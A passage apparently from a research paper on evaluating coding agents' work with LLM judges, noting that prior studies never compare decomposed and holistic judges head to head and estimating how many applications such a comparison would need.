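None of these studies gives a decomposed judge and a holistic judge the same large codebase and equal resources, then checks both against an independent result. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) comes close in scale, with 843 human-labelled verdicts on records of coding agents' work that average 49,400 tokens. But it measures how well judges check one criterion at a time and describes no holistic judge. The Scale AI study compared rubrics with a direct estimate in real projects, but only on small bug fixes.

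A direct comparison would need applications with tests that neither judge sees. The holistic judge would get the same specification, chance to run the code and budget as the decomposed judge, and could spend its budget on repeated gradings. Both judges would then decide which applications to accept.

Such a test would also need many applications. Suppose that exactly one of the two judges is right on 20% of them, and that one judge is 10 percentage points more accurate overall. Detecting that difference 80% of the time, at the 5% significance level, takes about 155 applications. If the difference is 5 points, it takes about 625. SaaSBench has 30 tasks, so a test this large would need several agents' attempts at each one. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, which would raise the number of attempts needed.
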